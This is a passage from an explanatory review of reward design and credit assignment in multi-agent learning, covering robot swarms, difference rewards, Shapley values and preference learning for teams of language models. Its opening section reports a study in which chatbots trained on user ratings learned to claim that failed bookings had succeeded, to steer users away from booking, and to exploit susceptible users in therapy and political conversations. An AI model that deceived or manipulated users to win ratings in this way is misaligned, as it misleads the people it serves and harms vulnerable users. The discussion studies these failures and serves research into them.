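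They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by warning a film fan that subtitles can be tiring. The filter missed many of these replies.

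In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly. A plausible explanation is that users gave higher ratings to the slightly worse replies among those that passed the filter, and the chatbot continued in the same direction. If so, a developer would have to remove unacceptable replies and also check which of two acceptable replies users prefer.

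Developers could also withhold information about the rater from the chatbot. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot trained on paid annotators' feedback usually knows nothing about who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have in common. But without information about its users, a chatbot can't adapt to their legitimate needs, and adapting to them is the main reason to model each teacher separately. Withholding the information would also not be enough, since the chatbot could often recognise susceptible users from the conversation itself.

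### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeatedly testing real people would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, possibly unethical. The researchers instructed the simulated users how to rate replies, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as a booking tool that never works.

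The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users sometimes reward harmful replies, which seems likely. People may enjoy being agreed with, judge advice before its consequences appear, or fail to see what the chatbot did on their behalf. Some may also rate dishonestly to make the chatbot worse. They could succeed without outvoting everyone else if the chatbot could recognise the kind of conversation in which the false ratings occur. The experiments did not include saboteurs, so they do not show how many would be needed.

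Some evidence from real people supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' feedback made language models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. These few cases can't establish that the training was responsible, especially as those platforms may also attract more vulnerable users. To find out, a company would need to compare how its chatbot treats different kinds of users before and after training on their ratings, using judges other than the users.

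## Rewarding the group as a whole

Someone who watches a swarm push a crate towards a door can see its progress, but often not which robots are helping. Supporters of team rewards argue that she doesn't need to know. She gives one score, such as how far the crate moved, and training applies it to every robot. If G is that score and b is the average score, the policy gradient becomes

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

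The same number, G − b, multiplies every robot's term, so a good result makes everything the robots did more likely.

The main argument for rewarding the group is that the owner cares about the crate's position. A score for each robot is only a guess at what helps, and training can exploit a bad guess. If the designer rewards robots for touching the crate, they may crowd around it and push from all sides, while a robot that moves a chair out of the way gets nothing. With a common score, no robot can gain at another's expense. *Local Communication Protocols for Learning Complex Swarm Behaviors with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hüttenrauch, 2017) defines a swarm as identical agents that run one policy, with a reward that depends on the state of the whole system.

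### What people can see in a swarm

Team rewards depend on people being able to judge a swarm without following each robot. Some evidence comes from SwarmControl.net, an online game that Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014) describe in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*. Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues (2017) reported in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* that more than 5,000 people had completed over 20,000 trials. The players steered simulated swarms by giving every robot the same push at the same moment, but they did not train the robots' policies.

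In one game, players used 100 robots to push a hexagon to a goal. The website randomly chose one of four views: every robot, an outline around the outermost robots, the swarm's average position, or the average position with an ellipse showing how spread out the robots were. Players who saw only the average position finished fastest, followed by those who saw it with the ellipse, those who saw every robot and those who saw the outline. The researchers had expected players with less information to be slower. In the 2014 results, the view with the ellipse was fastest, but in both reports the two average-position views beat the view of every robot. Early testers found it overwhelming to follow 100 robots. They found the outline confusing because a single robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched it.

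Players also coped well with large swarms and random disturbances. When the swarm's total strength stayed the same, completion times rose only gradually as the number of robots increased from 50 to 500. Random pushes up to twice as strong as the player's own increased completion times by only 40%.

These results may not carry over to training. The website recorded only successful trials, so a view that made many players give up could look better than it was. More importantly, a push that moves all the robots equally can't change the distance between two of them unless one hits something. Shahrokhi and colleagues proved that such a command directly controls only the swarm's average position and velocity. Much of the detail in the full view therefore showed things the players could hardly affect, whereas a teacher who trains a policy can change how robots behave relative to one another. Still,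 the experiment suggests people can work with a swarm's position and spread more easily than with 100 separate movements.

### Teams of identical and different robots

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared scoring robots individually with scoring them as a team. In the simulations, teams of ten small robots brought tokens to one side of an arena, and a computer program kept score instead of a human teacher. The robots' controllers evolved over 300 generations, and those with higher scores were more likely to become parents of the next.

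The robots in a team had either identical or different controllers, and the program chose parents by either individual scores or team totals. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks.

| Task | Who got the points | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Six small tokens, which one robot can move | The robot that delivered the token | Different controllers, individual selection |
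| Four large tokens, which need two robots | All ten robots | Identical controllers, either kind of selection |
| Six small and four large tokens | The robot that delivered a small token; all ten robots for a large one | Identical controllers, either kind of selection |

Teams with different controllers did better on the first task because they tested more candidates. A team of ten robots with different controllers tests ten at once, while a team with identical controllers tests one. When the number of controllers tested was made equal, teams with different controllers and individual selection did no better than teams with identical ones.

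On the two tasks with large tokens, identical controllers still performed best after Waibel and colleagues equalized the number of candidates and gave the points for each large token only to the two robots that moved it. They suggest that cooperation is easier to learn when a robot has only one kind of partner instead of nine.

When the robots in a team had identical controllers, selecting individuals rather than teams made no significant difference on any task. Suppose the two robots in team A score 4 and 0, and the two in team B score 3 and 3. If the program picks individual robots in proportion to their scores, it picks one from team A with probability 4/10. If it picks teams in proportion to their total scores, it also picks team A with probability 4/10. Which robot it picks from a team doesn't matter, because both carry the same controller. Keeping only the top scorers could make these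 probabilities unequal, but the researchers found no significant difference when they kept the best 30%.

The experiment is therefore better evidence for identical controllers than for team scores. When the robots had different controllers, selecting whole teams was inefficient because a good robot in a bad team was unlikely to become a parent. Selecting whole teams of different controllers gave the worst results on all three tasks once the program tracked which robot had delivered what. When the robots shared a controller, a team score neither helped nor hurt.

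### Learning from the behaviour of a whole swarm

A teacher may find it easier to demonstrate the behaviour she wants than to write a reward function for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. This looks difficult in a swarm because each agent's situation depends on all the other agents.

Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, showed that the problem becomes much simpler when the agents are interchangeable and share a policy. If two agents swap places, the situation of the swarm as a whole doesn't change, so each agent can now expect the reward the other could expect before the swap. Any two agents with the same observation therefore expect the same future reward. This lets the designer learn a single reward function from all the agents' experience, as if there were only one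 agent.

That function has the form R(o) = w · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of features of what an agent observes and w is a list of weights. The method finds the weights by repeating three steps:

1. Train a shared policy to maximise the current reward.
2. Run the swarm and average the features over all its agents.
3. Adjust the weights to favour features that are more common in the demonstrations than in the learned behaviour.

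In one test, the demonstrators were 200 simulated particles that each turned towards the average direction of their neighbours. The method learned to reward an agent for facing the same way as its neighbours, and the trained swarm lined up nearly as well as the original. The swarm did worse when the method estimated the features from one agent instead of all 200, and when the researchers used a simple hand-written reward.

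The method starts from the behaviour of the group but gives each agent a reward based on its own observation, so a swarm can be judged as a whole without giving every member the same reward. The test was favourable to the method, though, because the particles already followed a local rule. Šošić and colleagues leave open the question of when local rules can reproduce the behaviour of a centrally controlled swarm.

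### Showing only the final arrangement

The particles in that experiment could already do what the researchers wanted the new swarm to learn. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) presents *Demo-Cho*, a method that doesn't require a working example. A person places 20 simulated robots where they should end up, and the computer finds a way to get them there.

For each robot, Demo-Cho measures how close it is to each coloured region of the floor and to its nearest neighbour. If x is the distance and d is the width of the arena, closeness is

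10^(−2x/d)

This value is 1 when the robot has reached the landmark and 0.1 when it is half the arena's width away. For each landmark, the program sorts the 20 values from nearest to farthest. The sorted list keeps how near the nearest robot is to the black region, for example, but not which robot it is.

The program then looks for a weighted sum of these values that is higher for the demonstrations than for the swarm's current behaviour. Chocolate, an existing design tool, builds a new controller to maximise that sum, and the process repeats 50 times.

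The researchers gave five demonstrations for each of four tasks: gathering in a home area, gathering in one region while ignoring another, entering a shelter, and spreading out while avoiding forbidden areas. In simulation, Demo-Cho's controllers performed about as well as those from two methods that were given the correct scoring formula, though Demo-Cho used 50 times as many simulation runs. All three methods did worse on real robots, where Demo-Cho matched or beat the other two.

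The inferred objective was sometimes odd. For the task with forbidden areas, it rewarded having some robots close to those areas. The robots usually still spread out satisfactorily, but such an objective might fail in a different arena. The demonstrations also don't show how the robots should travel, so a teacher who wants the robots to avoid collisions along the way would have to specify this separately.

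### Steering the robots as a demonstration

Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, recorded the whole movement as an operator directed three simulated robots with commands such as "come" and "stop". They trained a network to distinguish these demonstrations from the policy's imitations, and rewarded the policy when the network classified its imitations as demonstrations. The network received measurements of the whole group, such as its average speed and how tightly it clustered, but not any individual robot's observations.

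The policy learned to stand still and to move at full speed but had trouble with gathering. The operator brought the robots together quickly and then left them there, so most of each recording showed robots standing still. The robots learned to stay mostly still and approach one another slowly.

In a task of carrying virtual items between two areas, the operator's demonstrations usually scored over 150, while no run of a policy trained directly on the task's reward reached 100. But the policies that imitated the operator moved at random and delivered items only by accident. Human demonstrations of how to control a group can therefore be very good without containing enough information for a robot to reproduce them.

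A teacher can train a small group of robots to work together by demonstrating for one robot at a time. In *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), a person steers one robot while the others follow what they have learned so far, then moves on to the next. On four simulated tasks with two or three robots, this worked at least as well as learning from a program that controlled all the robots nearly perfectly. Mattson and colleagues think the half-trained teammates helped because their mistakes let the demonstrator show how to recover. Each robot had its own policy, so the experiment didn't test the method with a shared one.

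### Sorting pictures of swarms

In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) used human judgements to search for new collective behaviours that a swarm could produce. They simulated 24 robots that all ran the same very simple controller. Each robot had one or two sensors that could only detect whether another robot was in view. They turned the robots' recent paths into small pictures, and a person sorted each picture into an existing group or started a new one.

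The program used the groups to train a network that converts each picture into a point described by five numbers. It took two pictures from the same group, a and p, and one from a different group, n, and minimised

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

Here ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the points for a and p. The loss is zero only when n is farther from a than p is by at least the margin m. Sorting 20 pictures into two groups of ten gives 20 × 9 × 10 = 1,800 such triplets for training.

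The computer then searched for controllers whose pictures lay far from those it had already found. With two sensors, it found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours, compared with 5.1 using expert-designed measurements. With one sensor, the averages were 6.0 and 5.8 respectively. The study identified two behaviours that were new for such simple robots. In one, a ring of robots circled inside another ring. In the other, which was rare, the robots followed a closed path with inward bends. Other searches found this second behaviour, but the method based on human judgements did not.

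The human labels made only a modest difference. Before anyone sorted a picture, the two-sensor network correctly placed p closer than n to a in 72.1% of test triplets. Human sorting, together with a filter that removed unpromising controllers, raised this to 74.3%. The experts' measurements scored 67.5%, so most of the gain over them came from training without human help.

### Several people teaching one swarm

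Few experiments, if any, seem to have had several people train one swarm with a shared policy. Kraus and Kuckling note that most research on imitation in swarms copies an existing program, and little of it uses human demonstrators. In the Twitch experiments, many people taught simulated robots, but they judged each robot separately.

Recent work on people and swarms is mainly about control. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) discusses four ways to convey an operator's intentions to a swarm. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an operator makes a gesture and describes what the robots should do in response, and a language model writes code that every robot runs. People used it to steer 50 simulated robots through a maze and split them into two groups. The operator can change the shared code while the robots run, which comes close to teaching, but the system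 is designed to suit one person's wishes.

Suppose one teacher shows all 20 robots gathered on a black region, and a second shows them all on a white region half the arena's width away. Each robot's closeness is 1 to the region it is on and 0.1 to the other, so its average closeness to each region over the two demonstrations is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, for a total of 11 per region. A swarm that splits into two groups of ten also has a total of 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 11 for each region, although neither teacher asked for a split. A method that used only the totals could not distinguish the two cases. Demo-Cho's sorted lists would distinguish them, but cannot show which region the swarm should choose.

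### Free riders

The usual objection to a team reward is that an agent can collect it without doing anything useful. Waibel and colleagues produced this problem in teams whose robots had different controllers and were selected individually. For 300 generations, the two robots that delivered a large token got five points each. After that, all ten robots in the team got one point each, so the total stayed the same. Cooperation soon collapsed. By generation 500, the teams were collecting a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones, and their overall scores had fallen.

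The new scoring put helpful robots at a disadvantage. Two robots that delivered a large token now earned one point each, the same as everyone else. A teammate that collected a small token in the meantime earned two points in total, so its controller was more likely to spread. As these controllers spread, fewer robots were left to move the large tokens.

This did not happen in teams with identical controllers. A robot that ignored large tokens could not gain an advantage over its teammates, because they ignored them too, and the team lost ten points for every large token left behind. The same reasoning applies to a swarm that learns by policy gradient with one θ and one team reward, because no separate policy can benefit from letting the others do the work.

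But a shared policy can still learn to be idle by mistake. If one robot stands still while the others move the crate to the door, the high score makes standing still more likely whenever any robot sees something similar. Later scores should correct this if more robots stop pushing and the crate slows down. In a large swarm, though, one idle robot barely changes the result, and the random effects of the other robots' actions can hide that small change for a long time.

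## Rewarding each agent for its contribution

The main reason to give each agent its own reward is that one idle robot is hard to detect from a large swarm's score. A short calculation shows how much this matters when the agents share a policy.

### How noise grows with the team

Let rᵢ be robot i's contribution to the team's score, minus the average contribution, so it averages to zero. Let gᵢ be ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ), the direction that makes robot i's action more likely. This also averages to zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. We assume the robots act independently and each contribution depends only on that robot's own action.

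With individual rewards, the update to θ is proportional to Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ. With a team reward, it is proportional to

(Σₖ rₖ)(Σᵢ gᵢ) = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ + Σᵢ≠ₖ rₖgᵢ

The extra terms multiply one robot's contribution by another robot's action. They average zero, so both updates have the same average, or signal, which grows in proportion to N. The noise, or typical deviation from that average, grows with the square root of the number of terms when the terms are random and unrelated. The individual update has N terms, so its noise grows like √N. The team update has N(N − 1) more terms, so its noise grows like N, as fast as the signal.

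Suppose each robot turns left or right with equal probability. A right turn succeeds 80% of the time and a left turn 20%. Success counts as +1 and failure as −1. If gᵢ is +½ for a right turn and −½ for a left turn, the sizes are as follows.

| Robots | Signal | Noise, individual rewards | Noise, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 4 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 40 | 5,800 |

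A robot training alone would make the worse turn more likely in 20% of its updates. With a team reward, 10,000 robots would do this in nearly 30% of updates, but with individual rewards they almost never would. Adding robots therefore gives a shared policy more useful data only if the designer can separate each robot's contribution.

Separate policies do even worse under a team reward, because the noise in each robot's update grows like √N while the signal stays fixed. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured this in a simple game where agents with separate policies assigned work to shared resources. The variance of an agent's update (its noise squared) rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

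A cleverer learning method can't fully escape the problem. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, considered n agents that each have one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. The average score can take only n + 1 values, so each trial reveals little about which of the 2ⁿ possible sets of right actions is the true one. They proved that learning a nearly optimal policy from team scores alone can take at least

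(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. For 100,000 traffic lights tested once a day, that is about 2,800 days. If each light had its own score, a single day would be enough in this noise-free example. The bound depends on every light having a different answer to learn, though. Lights that shared a policy and saw the same situation would have only one answer to find between them.

Bagnell and Ng also show the danger of simple individual rewards. In one simulation, agents looked after computers arranged in a ring, and a failed computer made its neighbours more likely to fail. Agents learned much faster from their own computers' rewards than from the team's. But those rewards did not account for the harm to neighbouring computers, so the agents were not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network.

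### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A *difference reward* counts an agent's effect on everyone else. If G is the team's score and G₋ᵢ is what the score would have been without agent i, the reward is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

In the earlier example of delivery robots sharing a narrow entrance, robot 2 gets a negative reward if the others would have delivered more parcels without it in the way. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls the "Wonderful Life" reward. Subtracting G₋ᵢ removes much of the noise that the other agents' activity adds to agent i's reward.

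It also keeps each agent's interests in line with the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* explains that this holds for any reward that subtracts from G an amount the agent's own action can't affect. The agent's action then changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes G. The average policy-gradient update is therefore the same as with a team reward, and only the noise differs.

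The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the whole score among the agents. If the agents join the team one at a time, each adds some amount to the score when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible joining order.

Suppose robots A and B both search an area worth 10 points, while robot C searches another worth 6. The team scores 16. Without A, B would still have found everything in the first area, so A's difference reward is 0, and so is B's. The Shapley value gives A and B 5 each, because each joins before the other in half of the possible joining orders and adds 10 when it does. Now suppose A could instead search an area worth 4 that no other robot is searching.

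| Reward | A | B | C | A, if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The team would gain 4 points if A moved. A would get more by moving under either the team score or the difference reward, although the team score would also give B and C more for something only A did. Under the Shapley value, A would get more by staying, since moving would mean giving up half of a large prize for the whole of a small one. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share a bonus after the work is done, but it can teach agents to crowd into the same place.

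The difference reward also has a weakness here. A and B each get zero, because the team would score the same if only one of them left. But the team loses 10 points if both leave at once, as they easily could if they share a policy and see the same thing.

### Learning the counterfactual

Computing G₋ᵢ requires a formula for the team's score, or a simulator that can replay events without agent i. Jakob Foerster and colleagues avoided this in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which introduced a method called COMA. It trains a network, the *critic*, to predict the team's future reward Q from the situation and everyone's actions. The quantity that multiplies agent i's update is then

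Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | oᵢ; θ) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

Here s is the overall situation, a is the list of all the agents' actions, and b runs over the actions agent i could have taken. The sum is the critic's estimate of the expected reward if agent i chose again from its policy while the other agents kept the same actions.

If robot A is equally likely to stay or move, and the critic correctly predicts 16 for staying and 20 for moving, the average is 18. Subtracting it gives staying −2 and moving +2. On a benchmark in which each agent controlled one unit in the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and reached better final performance than other methods of its kind. Foerster and colleagues expected COMA to be harder to use with large teams, because a critic that must consider every agent's actions is harder to train.

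Yang and Liu argue that the noise in COMA and in difference rewards still grows with the number of agents. This is not true of the left-or-right robots, where an exact difference reward removes all the noise from the other robots. Their claim is more plausible when each agent's effect depends on what many others do, or when the critic has to learn from noisy team scores.

Their own method uses engineering knowledge to assign credit. In a simulated data centre, they used a standard queueing model to calculate how busy each server should be, and gave each agent that assigns jobs credit for moving the servers it affects towards that level. With ten agents, the method scored −9.7, where zero would be best. A standard method using the shared reward scored −29.4 after two and a half times as much training. The new method also worked with 1,500 agents. But it requires someone to know what a good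 overall state looks like, which is hard to specify for a team of agents writing a report.

When agents affect only a few others, a simpler remedy is to leave rewards that an agent can't influence out of its update. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an upper limit on the variance of an agent's update, and this limit falls in proportion to the number of agents whose rewards are left out.

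### When teachers judge only the whole

If a teacher only compares recordings of the whole team, a learning method has to divide her judgement among the robots. The simplest way is to assume that the team's score is the sum of its members' scores:

P(teacher prefers recording A to B) = σ(Σᵢ rᵢ(A) − Σᵢ rᵢ(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each behaviour's score split into N parts. *O-MAPL* (2025) uses a more flexible version, in which a "mixing network" learns to combine the agents' individual values into a team value. O-MAPL trains the agents' policies directly from a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

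Such a split can be wrong even if it predicts every comparison. Suppose one robot always holds the door when another pushes, and the two actions are worth 4 points together. Giving 3 points to pushing and 1 to holding fits the comparisons just as well as the reverse. It helps if the robots share a reward function as well as a policy, because an action must then get the same score whichever robot takes it. But the recordings still have to vary in how many robots push and how many hold doors.

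Teachers can also judge agents one at a time. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) compared reward models trained on feedback about a whole swarm of uncrewed boats with models trained on feedback about individual boats. Team feedback was enough to distinguish good boats from poor ones on a simple task, but only individual feedback separated them clearly on a task where the boats interacted.

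In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) assign each agent its own teacher. They argue that people struggle to judge a whole team when its members have different jobs, such as attackers, defenders and supporters in a video game. Asking which teammate contributed more doesn't help much either, because a good defender and a good attacker do different things. So each teacher compares two recordings and picks the one in which their agent did its job better, which includes working well with the others.

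MAGPIE uses each teacher's comparisons to train a reward model for her agent, then trains the team on the sum of the agents' rewards. On benchmark tasks and a mobile-phone production line, it performed about as well as training on the true reward. Adding the rewards makes MAGPIE compatible with existing methods, but those methods then have to separate the agents' contributions again.

Mu and colleagues prove that maximising this total leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. However, a Nash equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. If a crate needs two robots to move it and both stand still, neither can move it alone, so standing still is also a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that every teacher is perfectly consistent.

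Having one teacher per agent is practical for a production line with a few different machines, but not for a hundred delivery robots. Since those robots share a policy, a few teachers could judge a random sample of them and use their judgments to train one reward model for all the robots.

### Preferences for teams of language models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, tested how much comparisons of whole teams can achieve. They used pairs of small language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each. In one task, one model wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one. In another, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main program that used it. The remaining tasks were dividing up calls to software tools and planning a trip.

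MAPL compares the pair's joint result with another pair's, trains a reward model on the winners and losers, and uses that model to improve the agents. It then repeats the process with new results. In the version shown below, the agents worked without seeing each other's output, and both learned from the same team reward. The first column is a quality score out of 100, and the others are percentages of tasks done correctly.

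| System | Summaries | Programs | Tool calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Pair trained on comparisons | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Pair trained on the true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| One untrained model of similar total size | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |

The pairs of agents clearly learned from comparisons of the whole team, especially about writing summaries. But on tool calls, the trained pair was still less than half as accurate as a single untrained model. Collecting 80 pairs of results over four rounds worked better than collecting all 80 beforehand, probably because agents that have not yet learned to cooperate show the annotator little cooperation to reward.

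The results also suggest that a learned critic can do harm when the reward is wrong. Adding a critic that saw both agents raised accuracy on tool calls from 43.8% to 53.4% when Liu and colleagues trained the pairs on the true reward, but cut it from 22.7% to 7.2% when they trained on the reward model. The critic learned from a faulty reward, and its own errors then made the updates worse. COMA would face the same problem if its rewards came from a small number of human comparisons.

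### Counterfactual credit against a shared reward

The most direct comparison for language models comes from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A "Thinker" wrote notes on a mathematics problem, and a "Solver" read them and gave the answer. The usual method rewarded both whenever the answer was right. The new method, CCPO, also had the Solver try the problem without the notes, and based the Thinker's reward on the difference:

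- If the notes turned a wrong answer into a right one, the Thinker got +1.
- If they made no difference, it got 0.
- If they turned a right answer into a wrong one, it got −1.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer at all, so its reward combined the results with and without notes.

The researchers trained the teams on 7,500 problems and tested them on several sets of new ones. Each entry below gives the percentage of correct answers with the shared reward, then with CCPO.

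| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

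CCPO did better in 13 of these 16 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The gains on MATH500 were between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points, and a score near 60% on its 500 problems can vary by chance by about two points either way. The large swings on AMC23 come from only 40 problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a fifth test, AIME25, the shared reward did better for both models with reported scores.

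The pattern was weaker with a different training algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 87.0% on MATH500 with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO. When an Olmo 3 model worked with a small Qwen model, the two methods scored almost the same on MATH500 (87.2% and 87.0%), but CCPO scored higher on AMC23 (80.0% compared with 72.5%).

The differences may be so modest partly because the Thinkers were not very useful. Removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 points for the smallest Qwen model and by only 1.4 and 1.6 points for the other two models tested. With just two agents, a shared reward also adds little noise. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about teams of a hundred agents, where the argument for individual credit is strongest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) notes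 that the Chinese company Moonshot has already reported up to 100 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.5 system and up to 300 for K2.6.

Researchers have also tried Shapley values on language-model teams. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), the SHARP method estimates them from a sample of possible teams, and its developers reported an average improvement of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. SHARP also rewards good use of tools, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the Shapley values.

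### The cost of asking "what if?"

Computing counterfactual credit usually requires rerunning the task. A difference reward needs one extra run per agent. Exact Shapley values need a score for every possible team, which is more than a million scores for 20 agents.

Assigning credit more finely takes more computation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) presents C3, a method that assigns credit to single messages. It returns to the moment before a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. Each alternative's credit is its score minus the average score of the others, so scores of 1, 0 and 0 give credits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A task with ten messages and four alternatives for each takes 40 partial runs, equivalent to about 20 full runs if the messages are evenly spaced.

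Nobody can repeat a morning's deliveries with the same traffic and one robot missing, whereas a computer can easily restart a mathematics problem. Estimating a delivery robot's contribution would therefore require a simulator or a critic, and either could be wrong.

Old records are a poor substitute for new runs, and Zhang proves that they may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool X on half of its tasks and tool Y on the rest, and always succeeds. It may be choosing between them based on information the records leave out. X might have worked on every task and Y only on those where the agent used it, or the reverse. The records are identical in both cases, so they can't show which tool is better.

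### Blaming the wrong agent

Even a new run can give misleading credit. Suppose the Thinker's notes have no effect and the Solver is right half the time with or without them. Comparing one run with notes to one without will then give the Thinker +1 a quarter of the time and −1 another quarter, by chance. The variance of this reward is 0.5, twice that of the shared reward. Averaging eight runs without notes would reduce it to about 0.28. Li and colleagues accordingly limit their claim of less noise to cases where the counterfactual is a good enough baseline.

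An agent can also be penalized for a teammate's weakness. If the Thinker writes correct notes and the Solver misreads them, the Thinker gets −1. This may usefully teach the Thinker to write notes that this Solver can follow, but it could also teach the Thinker to leave out correct steps, which would be bad if a better Solver later took over.

Alternatively, the agents can assess one another. Li and colleagues tested a method in which the Thinker and Solver each rated themselves and their partner, and the ratings could adjust a reward of +1 or −1 only slightly. With the Olmo 3 model, this method matched the shared reward on MATH500 and beat it on AMC23 by 85.0% to 82.5%, a difference of one problem in 40. Keeping the adjustment small makes sense because an agent can gain by overrating itself.

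### People or programs

In nearly all of this evidence, a program judged the agents. Liu and colleagues generated their "preferences" with a fixed formula, Li and colleagues checked answers automatically, and Mu and colleagues say that scripts or simple rules can act as teachers. These experiments show what training can do when credit is accurate, but they don't show whether people can assign credit accurately.

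People may not need to be very accurate when they judge individual robots. In the left-or-right example with 100 robots, suppose a teacher can either learn the team total, which is exactly how many robots turned right, or watch one robot and say whether it chose well. For training the shared policy, her judgement of one robot is as useful as the team total if she is correct 79% of the time. If she is correct 90% of the time, it is as useful as about three and a half team totals. If she is correct 60% of the time, she would have to judge about 12 robots to match one total.

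This calculation assumes that her mistakes are random and that the robots don't affect one another. But real mistakes may follow a pattern. A teacher might always credit the robot that gives the crate its last push and overlook the one that cleared the path, and more judgements would reinforce that error. To test this, researchers could give people a fixed amount of time to score either whole teams or single robots chosen at random, then train a shared policy on each set of scores. The comparison would be most useful on two tasks, one where the robots work independently and one where they must help each other.

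## One policy for all agents, or several

Even when a teacher correctly identifies the robot at fault, her correction changes every robot that shares its policy. This is the main reason to share a policy. A company can also add a robot by copying the software, with no further training, and engineers have only one set of parameters to store and inspect. However, a single fault reaches every copy, as it did with the chatbots trained on public ratings.

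In 1993 Ming Tan simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid and found that the hunters learned faster when they shared their policies or experience. In 2017 Gupta and colleagues trained a single neural network on the experience of a whole team. Sharing a network this way became common, but Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues note in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) that most researchers treated it as an implementation detail and few studied when it helps.

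### When sharing stops paying

A simple model shows what sharing gains and loses. Suppose N robots see the same view, but each has a slightly different ideal steering command because their loads differ. B is the average squared difference between a robot's ideal command and the fleet's average. Each robot receives k corrections, which are right on average but vary with variance V. If each policy outputs the average of its corrections, the expected squared errors are

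separate policies: V/k

shared policy: B + V/(Nk)

Sharing one policy among N agents divides the error from noisy feedback by N, but adds an error B that more feedback doesn't reduce. With ten robots, noise V = 1 per correction and B = 0.05, one correction per robot gives an error of 1 with separate policies and 0.15 with a shared one. The errors are equal at 18 corrections per robot. At 100 corrections per robot, the error is 0.01 with separate policies and 0.051 with a shared one.

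A shared policy should do better than separate ones when feedback is scarce and the agents are similar, but separate policies should overtake it as feedback accumulates. The model assumes that the shared policy has no input that identifies the robot it is controlling.

### A task that identical agents cannot do

In some tasks, agents have to behave differently even though they are physically identical and see the same thing. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Otherwise it scores 0.

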